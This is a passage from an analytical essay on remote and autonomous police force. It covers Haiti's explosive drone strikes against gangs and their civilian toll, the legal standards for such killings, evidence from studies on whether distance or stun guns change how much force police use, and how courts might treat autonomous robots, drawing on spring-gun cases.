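Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Haiti has ratified, forbids states from taking anyone's life "arbitrarily." Governments may suspend some of the covenant's rights in an emergency, but not this one.

The treaty doesn't specify when police may kill, so lawyers usually turn to the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. The principles aren't a treaty, but UN bodies use them to interpret Article 6. Under them, police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life." This is stricter than the American constitutional test, which requires only that officers act reasonably. The principles also apply in full during political instability or any other public emergency, which matters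 a great deal in Haiti.

Commanders also have duties when they plan and control an operation. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. Their superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. The suspects were carrying no weapons or detonator, and their car in Gibraltar contained no bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, with good reason, that they had to shoot. But it ruled by 10 votes to 9 that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life because of how officials had planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had made too little allowance for their intelligence being wrong.

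That court has no authority over Haiti, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, reads a similar duty into Article 6. In its General Comment 36 (2018), the committee expects states to plan police operations so as to minimize the risk to life. The duty is especially important for drone strikes because planners make many of the decisions before takeoff. They choose the target and the time, and they should know who else will be there and where the pilot can safely put the drone down if he decides not to strike.

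### The prime minister's task force

On March 1, 2025, Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé announced on X that a new "Task Force" was operating in the stronghold of Jimmy Chérizier, a gang leader known as Barbecue, and had "neutralized" several criminals. Amnesty International's *Haití* (2026) quotes the post, which didn't mention drones. According to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH, the authorities first publicly acknowledged using explosive drones that August, after one exploded in Kenscoff, south of the capital, and killed two police SWAT officers.

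The task force consists of police and army officers and foreign contractors, according to the *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026), which UN investigators wrote for the Security Council. It has operated without oversight from Haiti's National Police, the Associated Press reported in The Republic. RNDDH objects to leaving the drones with a team controlled by politicians and wants a unit that involves all of the country's law enforcement agencies.

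The main contractor is Vectus Global, run by Erik Prince, who founded the security company Blackwater. Vectus sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. They were still there in December 2026, so the government has presumably extended the arrangement. Amnesty, citing the UN human rights office, reports that Vectus carried out some operations jointly with Haitian forces and others alone. When Vectus operated alone, a company employee may have made the final decision to kill.

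American companies need a State Department license to provide military services abroad, and Vectus has one. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* describes it as a license to conduct the operations, but Human Rights Watch's narrower description, a license to export defense services to Haiti, is probably more accurate. Like the FAA's waivers for police drones, the license removes one legal obstacle for the operator but doesn't authorize force against anyone.

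A person flies each drone. The pilot wears a closed headset and watches the drone's camera feed until the explosion, as Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) explains. It is much less clear who tells the pilot whom to attack. Amnesty has asked the government to publish the legal framework, the criteria for choosing targets and the chain of command. Without this information, people outside the task force can't tell whether anyone must approve a strike or has the power to call it off.

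### Counting the dead

The fullest public count comes from Human Rights Watch (2026), which analyzed attacks reported by organizations working in Haiti. From March 1, 2025, to January 21, 2026, it counted 141 drone operations, which killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups.

*HAITI-Human rights group says hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including civilians*, the news agency CMC's account of the findings, also describes the interviews. Researchers interviewed five relatives of people killed or injured in a strike on September 20, 2025, and six community leaders, doctors and others who had visited the site, spoken to victims or treated them. They also interviewed a relative of a woman killed on January 1, 2026. The interviews therefore provide direct evidence about two strikes,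 and the count for the rest depends largely on other organizations' reports.

The campaign sped up toward the end of this period. Human Rights Watch counted 57 operations between November and January 21, up from 29 in the previous three months. More than 40% of the killings took place after December 1. The UN panel thinks the authorities wanted to show progress on security before the transitional government's mandate ended on February 7.

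The operations killed an average of 8.8 people each, and the deadliest killed 57. The average per drone must be lower, perhaps much lower, because a single operation can involve several drones. RNDDH lists one in May 2025 that used four and killed at least 25 people. Il Post, however, treats 8.8 as the number killed by each drone and contrasts it with Ukraine, where a similar drone usually kills one person.

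The UN human rights office counted 60 people outside the gangs killed and 49 injured by drones and helicopters up to January 15, 2026, according to a passage reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61*. Human Rights Watch reports that 43 adults and 17 children outside the gangs were killed, also a total of 60, and that 49 were injured. The two organizations probably relied on much of the same data, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

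About 95% of the dead were gang members, if the figures are right. That is very uncertain, because somebody has to decide whether a dead man in a gang's neighborhood belonged to the gang, often without access to the site. RNDDH adds that the foot soldiers dying in the strikes are mostly minors and young adults, and many children join gangs because of threats or because they have no other way to survive.

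Some UN figures also favor the drones. According to the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) by BINUH, the UN's office in the country, security operations killed at least 917 people from October to December 2025. Ground operations killed 498 of them, which leaves 419 for drones and helicopters. Of those killed on the ground, 55 (11%) had no ties to gangs, compared with 19 (about 5%) of those killed from the air. Bystanders may therefore have made up a smaller share of the people killed by explosive drones than of those killed by officers with rifles. The figures cover only one quarter and rely on the same uncertain judgments about who was in a gang, but they give critics of the drones reason to question whether sending in police on foot would be safer for residents.

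The UN panel found that security operations in 2025 consistently killed more civilians than they injured. In BINUH's figures for the last quarter, however, more people outside the gangs were injured (105) than killed (74). Deaths exceed injuries only when alleged gang members are included, with 917 dead and 462 injured. That could mean that the security forces were trying to kill people they might have arrested, or that wounded gang members went uncounted because they stayed away from hospitals.

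### The birthday party in Simon Pelé

The best-documented strike took place on September 20, 2025, in Simon Pelé, a poor neighborhood of narrow alleys. RNDDH interviewed victims, relatives and residents and published its findings a month later.

Steevenson Albert, a gang leader, was celebrating his birthday and had promised local children gifts and cash. At about 7:25 p.m., a drone came down where the children were waiting and killed several of them. A second drone hit the party's other area, which had a sound system for dancing and was near the gang's base, but Albert survived the attack.

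RNDDH counted at least 16 dead, eight of them children, and at least four injured. The six children it named were all girls, aged 3 to 12. Dieulanda Edmond, six, had stayed to play with friends while her mother bought food nearby. Debris struck a seven-year-old in the head as she played in front of her home. The adults included a man watching his niece, a street vendor on his way home and a woman who ran a fried-food stall.

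Other sources give different death tolls. Soon after the strike, the Miami Herald (2025) reported between 16 and 25 dead. Doctors Without Borders counted 13, including three children. Human Rights Watch found that the strike killed ten people outside criminal groups, nine of them children. RNDDH's count deserves the most weight because the group names 14 of the 16 people and describes how they died. The count may still be too low, because RNDDH says the second drone killed many adults at the sound system but places most of the victims it names elsewhere.

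The biggest disagreement is about the adults. RNDDH names eight adults and links none of them to the gang, whereas Human Rights Watch counted only one adult bystander. The published accounts don't explain the difference.

It is also uncertain why the first drone exploded among the children. The Miami Herald reported that the drones missed their target and that a propeller may have caught in power lines. RNDDH believes that operators had begun to target civilians, citing this strike and one two weeks earlier that killed 11 people downtown who had no known gang ties. But the deaths are not proof of the pilots' intent, because a drone that hit a power line could have killed the same children.

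Under *McCann*, the planners may have been at fault even if the explosion was an accident. They sent explosives after dark into a crowded neighborhood where children had gathered for presents, and they should have expected power lines there. If they knew about the children, they should have called off the strike, and if they didn't, they knew too little about the party to attack it.

RNDDH reported a month later that the prime minister's office had said nothing about the deaths. Albert had many of the bodies taken to a morgue and helped destitute parents pay for funerals. The UN panel found that gangs had used the harm from drone strikes to increase their control over neighborhoods, partly by paying for funerals and medical care.

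### The strikes in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, drone strikes killed 41 people who were not gang members and injured 28, according to UN figures quoted by Amnesty. The injured included two girls, aged seven and nine, hurt when a drone fell into the courtyard of their home. Small Wars Journal mistakenly reports that all 69 were killed in one strike on a gang leader's house.

The numbers then fell. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports that drones killed or injured nine people outside the gangs between April and June, six of them children. From July to September, drone attacks killed at least four people, including two children, and injured ten, according to UN News' *Haiti* (2026). The Jamaica Gleaner's *UN reports more than 4,500 killed in Haiti gang violence this year* (2026) reports that security operations of all kinds killed at least 514 people in that quarter, but doesn't separate deaths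 by drone from deaths by gunfire.

Bystander casualties may have fallen because pilots became more careful or just because they flew fewer strikes. Il Post reported on December 2 that the campaign was continuing but had recently slowed because gangs had left some of the central neighborhoods where the task force struck most often.

El Salvador, which sent 2,500 troops to Haiti in October 2026, has also brought its own explosive drones. Three of its soldiers died in an explosion on November 20. Coto (2026), in *El Salvador’s leader Bukele reveals how 3 Salvadoran soldiers died fighting gangs*, reports President Nayib Bukele's account. A drone carrying a grenade was running out of battery, and its operators couldn't steer it to a completely safe place to crash. One corporal held it off the ground while another tried to remove the grenade, which exploded.

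As the accident shows, a drone pilot who decides not to strike still has a live explosive in the air and a few minutes of battery left, whereas an officer with a rifle can lower it. This gives the pilot a reason to strike even when he has doubts. Before every flight, planners who take the duty to minimize deaths seriously would choose a safe place to land or crash the drone.

The terms of the Salvadoran mission are secret, according to El Faro's *Three Salvadoran Soldiers Killed in Haiti in Opaque Operation Outside U.N. Framework* (2026). A third force, the UN-authorized Gang Suppression Force, told Il Post that it uses drones only for surveillance. If this force were holding territory without explosive drones, that would be good evidence that they are unnecessary, but it has not yet fully deployed.

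### Law enforcement or armed conflict?

Suppose a gang member is eating lunch at his gang's base, with his rifle in the next room. Under human rights law, police may not kill him, because he isn't about to kill anyone. The law of armed conflict might allow it, because in a war government forces may attack people whose continuing job is to fight for the other side, even when those people pose no immediate danger. Government forces may also accept some civilian deaths if these aren't excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

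The choice between the two bodies of law therefore matters most for the roughly 1,180 dead whom Human Rights Watch did not list as children or bystanders. Under human rights law, the government would have to show that killing each of them was unavoidable to protect someone's life, whereas under the law of armed conflict it could often justify a killing by showing that the person was a fighter.

Fighting between a state and an armed group counts as an armed conflict if the violence is intense enough and the group is organized enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out this test in its 1995 *Tadić* decision. The group's motive doesn't matter, so a gang that fights for money can qualify.

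Haiti probably meets the first condition. The UN counted 5,915 killings in 2025, more than half of them during security operations. Gangs control about 90% of the capital, and at least one gang has rifles powerful enough to damage vehicles. Foreign soldiers have now joined the army and police in fighting the gangs.

It is less clear whether the gangs are organized enough. The largest belong to a coalition called Viv Ansanm, whose members appear to share ammunition and send each other reinforcements. But they also fight each other. In December 2025, a clash between gangs in the Bel Air neighborhood killed 86 people, and fighting among gangs killed another 463 between April and June 2026. Because of this infighting, the coalition may not have enough of a common command. Some of the larger gangs could still qualify individually, since they have stable leaders and have held territory for years.

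Human rights organizations mostly treat the campaign as law enforcement, and Amnesty does so explicitly. Human Rights Watch also applies the police standard, calling the strikes "apparently unlawful" and concluding that at least some appear to be deliberate extrajudicial killings. Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026) wrongly extends that description to all 1,243 deaths. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called the lethal force against gangs unnecessary, disproportionate and probably illegal, according to the Associated Press. In November 2026, he urged all forces in Haiti to kill only when unavoidable to protect life from an imminent threat. RNDDH invokes both bodies of law without choosing between them.

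Neither the prime minister nor the police answered Human Rights Watch's requests for comment. The best argument for the strikes is that the gangs are heavily armed and hold most of the capital. Police in Dallas had surrounded one man and could have waited, but waiting in Port-au-Prince leaves residents under the control of people who rob, rape and murder them, and police often can't get in to make arrests. RNDDH is angry about Simon Pelé, but it accepts that these conditions explain the use of drones and thinks drones could be effective if the authorities used them properly.

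Human rights law judges proportionality by comparing the harm that police do with the harm they prevent. RNDDH, which also calls the drones proportional, compares them instead with the gangs' many automatic weapons. On September 2, 2025, drones attacked a roadside post where a gang was extorting money from drivers and pedestrians. Gang members have raped women at other such posts, but police may not kill someone just to stop extortion. They would need evidence that the people at this post were about to kill somebody.

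Human rights law would still allow some explosive drone strikes. In the summer of 2026, gang members in Kenscoff shot dead more than 36 people in the courtyard of a Protestant church. A drone pilot who saw that attack begin could lawfully have killed the gunmen if nothing less would have stopped them and the blast wouldn't have killed the people he was trying to save. But as Human Rights Watch points out, officials have not indicated that the actual strikes responded to threats of this kind.

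The argument from necessity also depends on what the strikes achieve. The UN panel says that they and other operations have slowed the gangs' advance in the capital. A clergyman told Il Post that drones had helped police capture a strategic hilltop near Kenscoff. But by March 2026, the security forces hadn't fully retaken any gang territory, and every top gang leader was still free. Gangs driven out of Bel Air and another neighborhood earlier in 2026 had begun to return by the fall. Informants in the police and government often warn the leaders, who leave with their most trusted men while the lower ranks stay behind. Drones can't stop these warnings, and killing more of the lower ranks is a poor substitute for finding the informants.

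On this evidence, many of the strikes were probably unlawful if human rights law sets the standard. If Haiti is in an armed conflict, attacks on armed men at gang bases are much easier to defend. Even then, a boy who only carries messages or collects money for a gang may not count as a fighter, and the strike on the birthday party would still be very hard to justify. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions, such as striking when the target isn't surrounded by children.

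Either way, Haiti has to investigate killings that may have been unlawful. BINUH said in its report on late 2025 that it had received no information about any investigation into deaths in these operations, and Amnesty reported in May 2026 that none appeared to be under way. Prosecuting senior officials has also become harder. In December 2025, the transitional government gave a special High Court of Justice sole jurisdiction over crimes they commit in office, and any decision would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The UN panel considers such prosecutions virtually impossible.

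## Whether distance makes police use more or less force

Supporters of police robots predict that officers at a distance will use less force, and opponents predict that they will use more. Each side made its claim in San Francisco, and both claims are plausible.

Some argue that police would use less force from a distance because an operator has time, cover and no reason to fear for his life, so he can wait to see whether a man reaching into his coat is drawing a gun. According to the Policing Project, some supporters add that the operator could use an irritant instead of a gun.

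Distance could lead police to use more force because a figure on a screen may seem less human than a person in the room, and because people tend to use a tool more often when it puts little strain on them. Guariglia made both points to 404 Media in July 2026. He said an officer with a baton or a Taser still has to face a fellow human, while pressing a button would be "so much less emotionally and physically burdensome."

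Robots could reduce police shootings while increasing the use of force overall. Suppose that in 100 standoffs without a robot, police shoot two people and gas ten. In 100 standoffs with a robot, they shoot one person and gas thirty. The robot has halved the shootings but more than doubled the total uses of force, so whether a study finds that robots reduce force may depend on which of these it counts.

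### What happened when police got stun guns

The best evidence on whether police overuse a convenient weapon comes from stun guns, which many departments bought in the hope of reducing shootings. In March 2010, the Chicago police issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers. Until then, the department had mostly limited them to sergeants and field training officers. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) compared how use of force changed among patrol officers and among the sergeants and trainers, who had Tasers throughout, because anything that affected the whole city, such as a rise in crime, should have affected both groups. Their data covered 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015.

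Ba and Grogger estimated that Tasers raised patrol officers' total use of force by about 10% over the first two and a half years, though the result was only marginally significant. In late 2012, the department bought a new model and retrained its officers, with more material on health risks and legal liability. After that, the estimated effect was a 14% reduction. But patrol officers were using force about as often as before they had Tasers, at 2.63 incidents a month per 100 officers compared with 2.59. The estimate shows a reduction because the comparison group's rate had risen, and Ba and Grogger assume that patrol officers' rate would have risen just as much without Tasers.

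They found no significant fall in gun use in either period, and reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). The evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 733 of the incidents involved guns. The margin of error for the later period runs from a modest rise in gun use to a fall of more than three-quarters, so Tasers could have prevented quite a few shootings without the data showing it.

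Two other studies suggest that Tasers do replace some gunfire. In a training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe, researchers gave Tasers to 32 officers and withheld them from another 32. When officers faced potentially lethal resistance, 17 of those without Tasers resorted to their guns, compared with 7 of those with Tasers. Nobody was in real danger, though, and officers may behave differently when they are. Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck studied changes in how strictly federal appeals courts limited Tasers and found that stricter rulings were associated with more fatal police shootings, according to UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024). If that relationship is causal, a ban on less-lethal robots might also lead to some deaths. But each court covers a large region, and other things may have changed there at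 the same time.

The City of London police, who cover the capital's financial district, ran a randomized trial from June 2016 to June 2017, comparing 400 shifts with Tasers to 400 without. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, report that, compared with officers on shifts without Tasers, officers carrying them used force 48% more often and colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19% more often. Officers fired a Taser only twice during the year. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Barak Ariel suggested that the sight of a weapon makes some suspects aggressive and that officers respond in kind. He recommended hiding the Tasers, which would be hard to do with a weapon on a robot.

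The evidence for the increase is stronger than the evidence for its cause. To explain it, Ariel's team pointed to assaults on officers, which numbered six on Taser shifts and three on the others. With only nine assaults, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The Police Federation, which represents officers, told PoliticsHome that officers with Tasers go to more of the dangerous calls. Randomizing the shifts wouldn't remove this problem, because dispatchers assign the calls afterwards. Some of the 48% increase may therefore be due to the calls officers attended.

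A less-lethal weapon can also make an encounter more dangerous if it fails. APM Reports (2019) found more than 100 fatal police shootings between 2015 and 2017 in which the person had become more aggressive after police fired a Taser. The journalists started from fatal shootings, so their sample leaves out every encounter that a Taser ended safely. The cases do show a risk that pepper drones would share, since a person with gel in their eyes may still be able to fire a gun.

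The evidence on injuries is more favorable. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, a literature review, reports that in most comparisons suspects were 30% to 78% less likely to be hurt after police adopted stun guns. In one comparison, they were more than six times as likely to be hurt. Results like these depend partly on whether researchers count the small punctures from the darts. One study cited by Ba and Grogger put the injury rate at 81% with the punctures and 32% without. An injury rate per incident also leaves out any harm from having more incidents. In Chicago, officers suffered fewer injuries after the change, but civilians did not.

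Like a stun gun, a pepper drone is quick to use, rarely fatal and fairly easy to justify. Police who get one will probably use more force in total, at least at first, and good training may limit the increase. The stun-gun studies are much weaker evidence about the effect of distance, because an officer firing a Taser stands within about 30 feet of the suspect and may be in danger. They are almost irrelevant to explosives, because few officers would treat explosives as a convenient alternative to talking.

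### Experiments on harming through a screen

The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues asked 317 students to kill ladybugs. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that each student received ten ladybugs in capsules and had to put at least two into a grinding machine. Some students sat two feet from the machine, and others ran it over a video link. The machine was a fake, and no ladybugs died. The students on video killed more. Those who thought the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was in the same building. If the same is true of police, an operator parked outside a house would feel nearly as detached as one in another state.

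It is far from certain that this result applies to police use of force, because the targets were ladybugs and the participants were students, not trained officers. The experiment also could not show whether taking people out of danger makes them less likely to kill, because the students in the room were as safe as those on video.

In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) had 46 participants give medical advice to a young woman, either face to face or by video. The participants didn't know she was working with the researchers. One question was whether she should choose a painful treatment or a painless but less effective one. Video made no difference overall, but among participants who defined themselves mainly through their relationships with others, 91% recommended the painful treatment by video and only 44% did in person. This subgroup was about half of an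 already small sample, and recommending the more effective treatment isn't necessarily callous. Participants on video also reported putting more effort into assessing her situation, and may have felt slightly more relaxed, which is closer to what supporters of robots would predict.

An operator may also misjudge people he can't identify. In five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) found that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, and so worry less about harming them. A police operator who sees an unexpected figure near a gunman in an apartment building could easily make the same mistake, even though the building isn't a combat zone.

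### Military drone crews

Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown drones, interviewed 111 American crew members who had killed people remotely. He found that they were mentally engaged in combat and that killing affected them. None thought the work was like playing a video game. Madeleine Rauch and Shaz Ansari also found that drone operators felt strong emotions. They use the term "distanciated intimacy" for the bond that operators form with people whose daily lives they watch on a screen, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

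This is good evidence against the claim that a screen always makes killing feel unreal, but it doesn't show that crews kill less, because a person can be upset about a strike and still carry it out. Everyone Campo interviewed had killed, and they were talking to an Air Force officer. He also found that crews who had tracked a target for a long time reacted about the same as those who hadn't, which doesn't fit well with the theory that watching someone's daily life makes killing him hard.

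About 4% of the crew members had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of them had tried to hide this from their superiors. A police operator may be the last person who can stop an unjustified use of force, and he is less likely to stop it if he has to invent a technical fault to avoid trouble.

Casualty figures are better evidence than interviews of what crews did. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, drone engagements were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as engagements by manned aircraft, according to CNA, a research organization that works for the American military. Geographical Imaginations' *'That others may die'* notes that when civilians were killed or injured, the number per incident was similar. CNA points to planning and training, as well as the aircraft, to explain the difference. The comparison is also weak evidence about distance, because the pilot of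 a manned aircraft is also far from his target and usually safe from it. In Haiti, by contrast, bystanders made up a smaller share of those killed from the air than of those killed by forces on the ground, according to UN figures for late 2025. In both countries, the drones may have had different targets from the forces they were compared with.

### Standoffs that ended without injury

No published study seems to compare standoffs in which police used a robot with similar ones in which they didn't. Brandon Karr, who started the police drone program in Pearland, Texas, told the FAA that drones alone can clear 24% to 25% of emergency calls. That saves officers' time, but few calls that a camera can resolve would otherwise have led to force.

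The rest of the evidence consists of individual cases. A well-known recent one is the Sacramento standoff of June 18, 2026, when deputies used a magnet attached to a drone to take a knife from a man. Someone had reportedly seen him with a gun earlier, and deputies thought he was playing dead or lying in wait, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. DroneXL (2026) adds that one of his hands was hidden under his body.

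Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* describes the man as apparently unconscious. Commenters on *Robot Police Officers*, a 2026 post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubted that the magnet would have worked if he had tightened his grip, and they are probably right. The case proves that a cheap drone can take a knife from a man who isn't holding on to it, but the drone may not have prevented a shooting. Without it, deputies might have waited, or gone in and found him just as helpless.

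The ending also complicates the argument that safety makes police gentler. Deputies had removed the knife and learned that the man was barely conscious, but they still sent in the dog that bit him. They had some reason to be careful, because his hand was hidden and he might have had a gun. But keeping officers out of danger did not prevent the bite, which was the only injury in the case.

Three days after that standoff, police in Colorado Springs answered a call about two men fighting at a mobile home park, possibly with a gun. A drone was overhead in 27 seconds, according to DroneXL (2026). The operator saw a man with a knife and flew lower, which helped officers break up the fight before anyone got hurt. The drone's speed may well have helped, but some fights end on their own or when a patrol car arrives.

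Both videos came from the police, who have little reason to publicize a drone that made matters worse. The Greensboro conversation by robot and the Los Angeles County case in which a robot took a suspect's gun are also encouraging. But in Hiram and Dixmont, officers shot men soon after a robot's charge went off. Individual cases like these can't show how often robots succeed or fail.

### A study that could decide the matter

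A convincing study would assign robots to police departments at random. Researchers could recruit departments that have none and divide them into three groups. One group would get unarmed robots, another would get robots that can release an irritant, and the third would wait a few years before getting any. Comparing unarmed robots with no robots would show the effect of distance, and comparing the two kinds of robot would show whether police overuse a convenient weapon. The trial would have to exclude explosives, because assigning them at random would be indefensible and police would use them too rarely to measure any effect.

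Before the trial, the researchers would define which calls count, such as every report of an armed person who refuses to come out, and they would include all of those calls even when the robot stayed in the truck. Otherwise, commanders might send robots to the easier standoffs, which would make the robots look safer than they are. Dispatchers would have to assign calls without regard to who had a robot, to avoid the problem in London. The trial should also last several years, since the effect in Chicago changed after retraining.

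A study of whether distance changes how often standoffs injure civilians would need many standoffs. Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024), in *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, cite research finding that 40% to 50% of incidents in which police use force injure a civilian. If police used force in half of all standoffs, at least 20% of standoffs would injure a civilian. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 standoffs in each group, and more if standoffs within a department tend to resemble each other.

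Deaths would be much harder to study. American police killed at least 1,314 people in 2025, according to Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026). The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so that averages about one death per agency every 14 years. Detecting a fall in deaths from 4% of standoffs to 3% would take more than 5,000 standoffs in each group.

A smaller experiment could start much sooner. Researchers could randomly assign officers to face the same staged encounters either in the room or at a robot's controls. In some encounters the actor would draw a gun, and in others a phone. The researchers would record how long each officer waited and how often officers used force when the actor was unarmed. Officers in the room would need to face some discomfort, such as being hit by paint rounds, because otherwise the experiment would share the ladybug experiment's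 flaw.

Existing records are not good enough for the full trial. Police departments report their use of force to the FBI voluntarily, according to News From The States. Texas and California require departments to report shootings, including nonfatal ones, and Nix, in *The Killing Cascade*, describes using those reports to analyze 3,715 shootings. The reports are a good model for mandatory reporting, but they leave out gas, ramming and every standoff that ended without a shot.

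For each standoff, a department would need to record whether a robot was available, what it carried, who approved its use, and what the operator could see. It would also need to record all force used by anyone at the scene, how badly people were hurt, and whether the force came before or after the robot went in. Without the timing, researchers could not tell whether a robot provoked a shooting or arrived too late to prevent it.

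## Whether autonomy changes the analysis

In every known case of a police robot hurting someone, a person triggered the force. Software already handles much of the other work, including flying, following cars and patrolling. Other programs read license plates, match faces or raise an alarm when a camera shows something that looks like a gun. Isaacs and colleagues mention South Korean patrol robots designed to detect aggressive behavior.

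There is no public evidence that a police robot has shot, sprayed or rammed a person on its own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation knew of no such case when it called for a ban on armed police robots, autonomous or not, and none seems to have come to light since. But the remaining technical step is small. In 2022, the Israeli army installed turrets in the West Bank city of Hebron that can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the target and a soldier fires.

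Police software is closer to selecting a target than to using force. When a gun detector flags a student and officers rush to the school, the software has selected him, but people decide what to do to him.

After the Dallas killing, a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, argued that legal responsibility is the same whether the operator sends a bomb in by remote control or carries it in himself. The ACLU similarly wrote that the choice of weapon doesn't necessarily change the constitutional test. Both arguments assume that a person decided to use force on a particular suspect. With an autonomous robot, nobody makes that decision when the force is used, so a court would have to find an earlier decision to judge.

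### A decision made in advance

Under *Graham v. Connor*, courts judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. A programmer isn't on the scene, may have written the rule for using force a year earlier, and knows nothing about the person it will be applied to.

A court would probably still find a seizure if a robot used force without a person deciding to at that moment. The roadblock in *Brower* counted as a seizure even though nobody made a decision as the driver reached it. The Supreme Court also noted that police can seize the wrong person, as long as they meant to seize somebody. A bystander whom a robot mistook for a gunman could therefore sue under the Fourth Amendment. If the robot fired because of an electrical fault, however, the shooting might count as an accident rather than a seizure.

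It is harder to say whether the seizure was reasonable. It makes more sense for a court to examine the decision to switch the robot on. A commander would have to show that using the software in that building was reasonable, given who might be inside and how often the software makes mistakes. If the court instead asked whether a reasonable officer with the robot's sensor data would have fired, it could excuse a department that sent out badly tested software and whose shot happened to be justified.

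Courts already take a similar approach to police dogs. When a handler sends a dog into a dark house where he can't see whom it bites, courts ask whether he acted reasonably in releasing it. In *Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998), a federal appeals court let a woman sue after an officer sent a dog into her house, allegedly without a shouted warning, and it attacked her while she slept.

By this reasoning, a programmer's decision can't justify force by itself, but a commander's decision to deploy the robot sometimes could. Suppose a gunman is firing into a crowded street from a warehouse, and police are sure that nobody else is inside. Almost any target the software picks will be the right one. In a school hallway, the commander can't know that the software will pick the right target. Even in the warehouse, the man may drop his rifle a second before the robot fires, so the software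 would have to recognize a surrender as reliably as it recognizes a gun.

### Spring guns

Judges have long dealt with machines that shoot people when nobody is there to decide. The best-known case is *Katko v. Briney* (1971), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts*. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty Iowa farmhouse that intruders had broken into for years. They tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. When Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, the gun fired and destroyed part of his shinbone. A jury awarded him $30,000.

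The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award under the rule that a landowner may not do with a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man for taking fruit jars, so they could not set a shotgun to do it. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, suggested that the case might matter for machines that guard property.

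If courts applied the rule to police, neither programming a robot nor putting up signs would give a department any power that its officers lack. A legal treatise that the Iowa court quoted explains that an owner can't gain the right to inflict serious harm by announcing that he will.

The converse of the rule is less helpful. Many courts have excused a spring gun if the intruder turned out to be someone the owner could lawfully have shot in person. By that reasoning, an autonomous robot's use of force would be lawful if it happened to hit a would-be murderer, no matter how poorly the robot had selected its target.

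The Supreme Court of California rejected that reading for criminal cases in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Don Ceballos had wired a pistol to his garage door, and it shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face while Ceballos was out. He argued that he could lawfully have shot the boy himself if he had been home. The court replied that the exception makes guilt depend on luck, so it doesn't tell anyone how to behave. It added that a person who is present may realize that deadly force isn't needed, but that deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion." Courts still punish people who set such traps. An Illinois man received 30 years in prison for rigging a shotgun in his shed that killed a trespasser in 2018, according to ABA Journal's *Murder conviction upheld for man who rigged shotgun booby trap*.

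Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, faulted spring guns because they can't tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose a suitable amount of force or give a warning. A modern robot with cameras and software, though, can at least attempt all three. One spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop, and good recognition software might have spared him. The old cases therefore count against an autonomous robot only to the extent that it does these tasks badly.

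Supporters of milder autonomous force could take some encouragement from Bohlen and Burns. Barbed wire also injures people without anyone judging them first, and courts have generally tolerated it because the injuries are slight and people can see the fence or expect one. By analogy, police might defend a robot that sprays pepper gel at anyone who enters a marked area. But people can keep away from a fence because it stays in place, whereas a drone flies toward people who may have every right to be where they are.

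The spring-gun cases concern private owners, who have narrower powers to use force than police do. The cases are a useful guide to how judges might reason, but they wouldn't bind a court in a Fourth Amendment case.

### Judgment without fear

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2016 that the case against fully autonomous weapons is even stronger in policing than in war. A soldier may often attack someone for belonging to the enemy's forces, but a police officer has to judge what a particular person is about to do and has a duty to protect the public. Heyns opposed any use of fully autonomous weapons in policing. He accepted automation that gives people more control, but thought those people should be held to a higher standard because they have fewer excuses.

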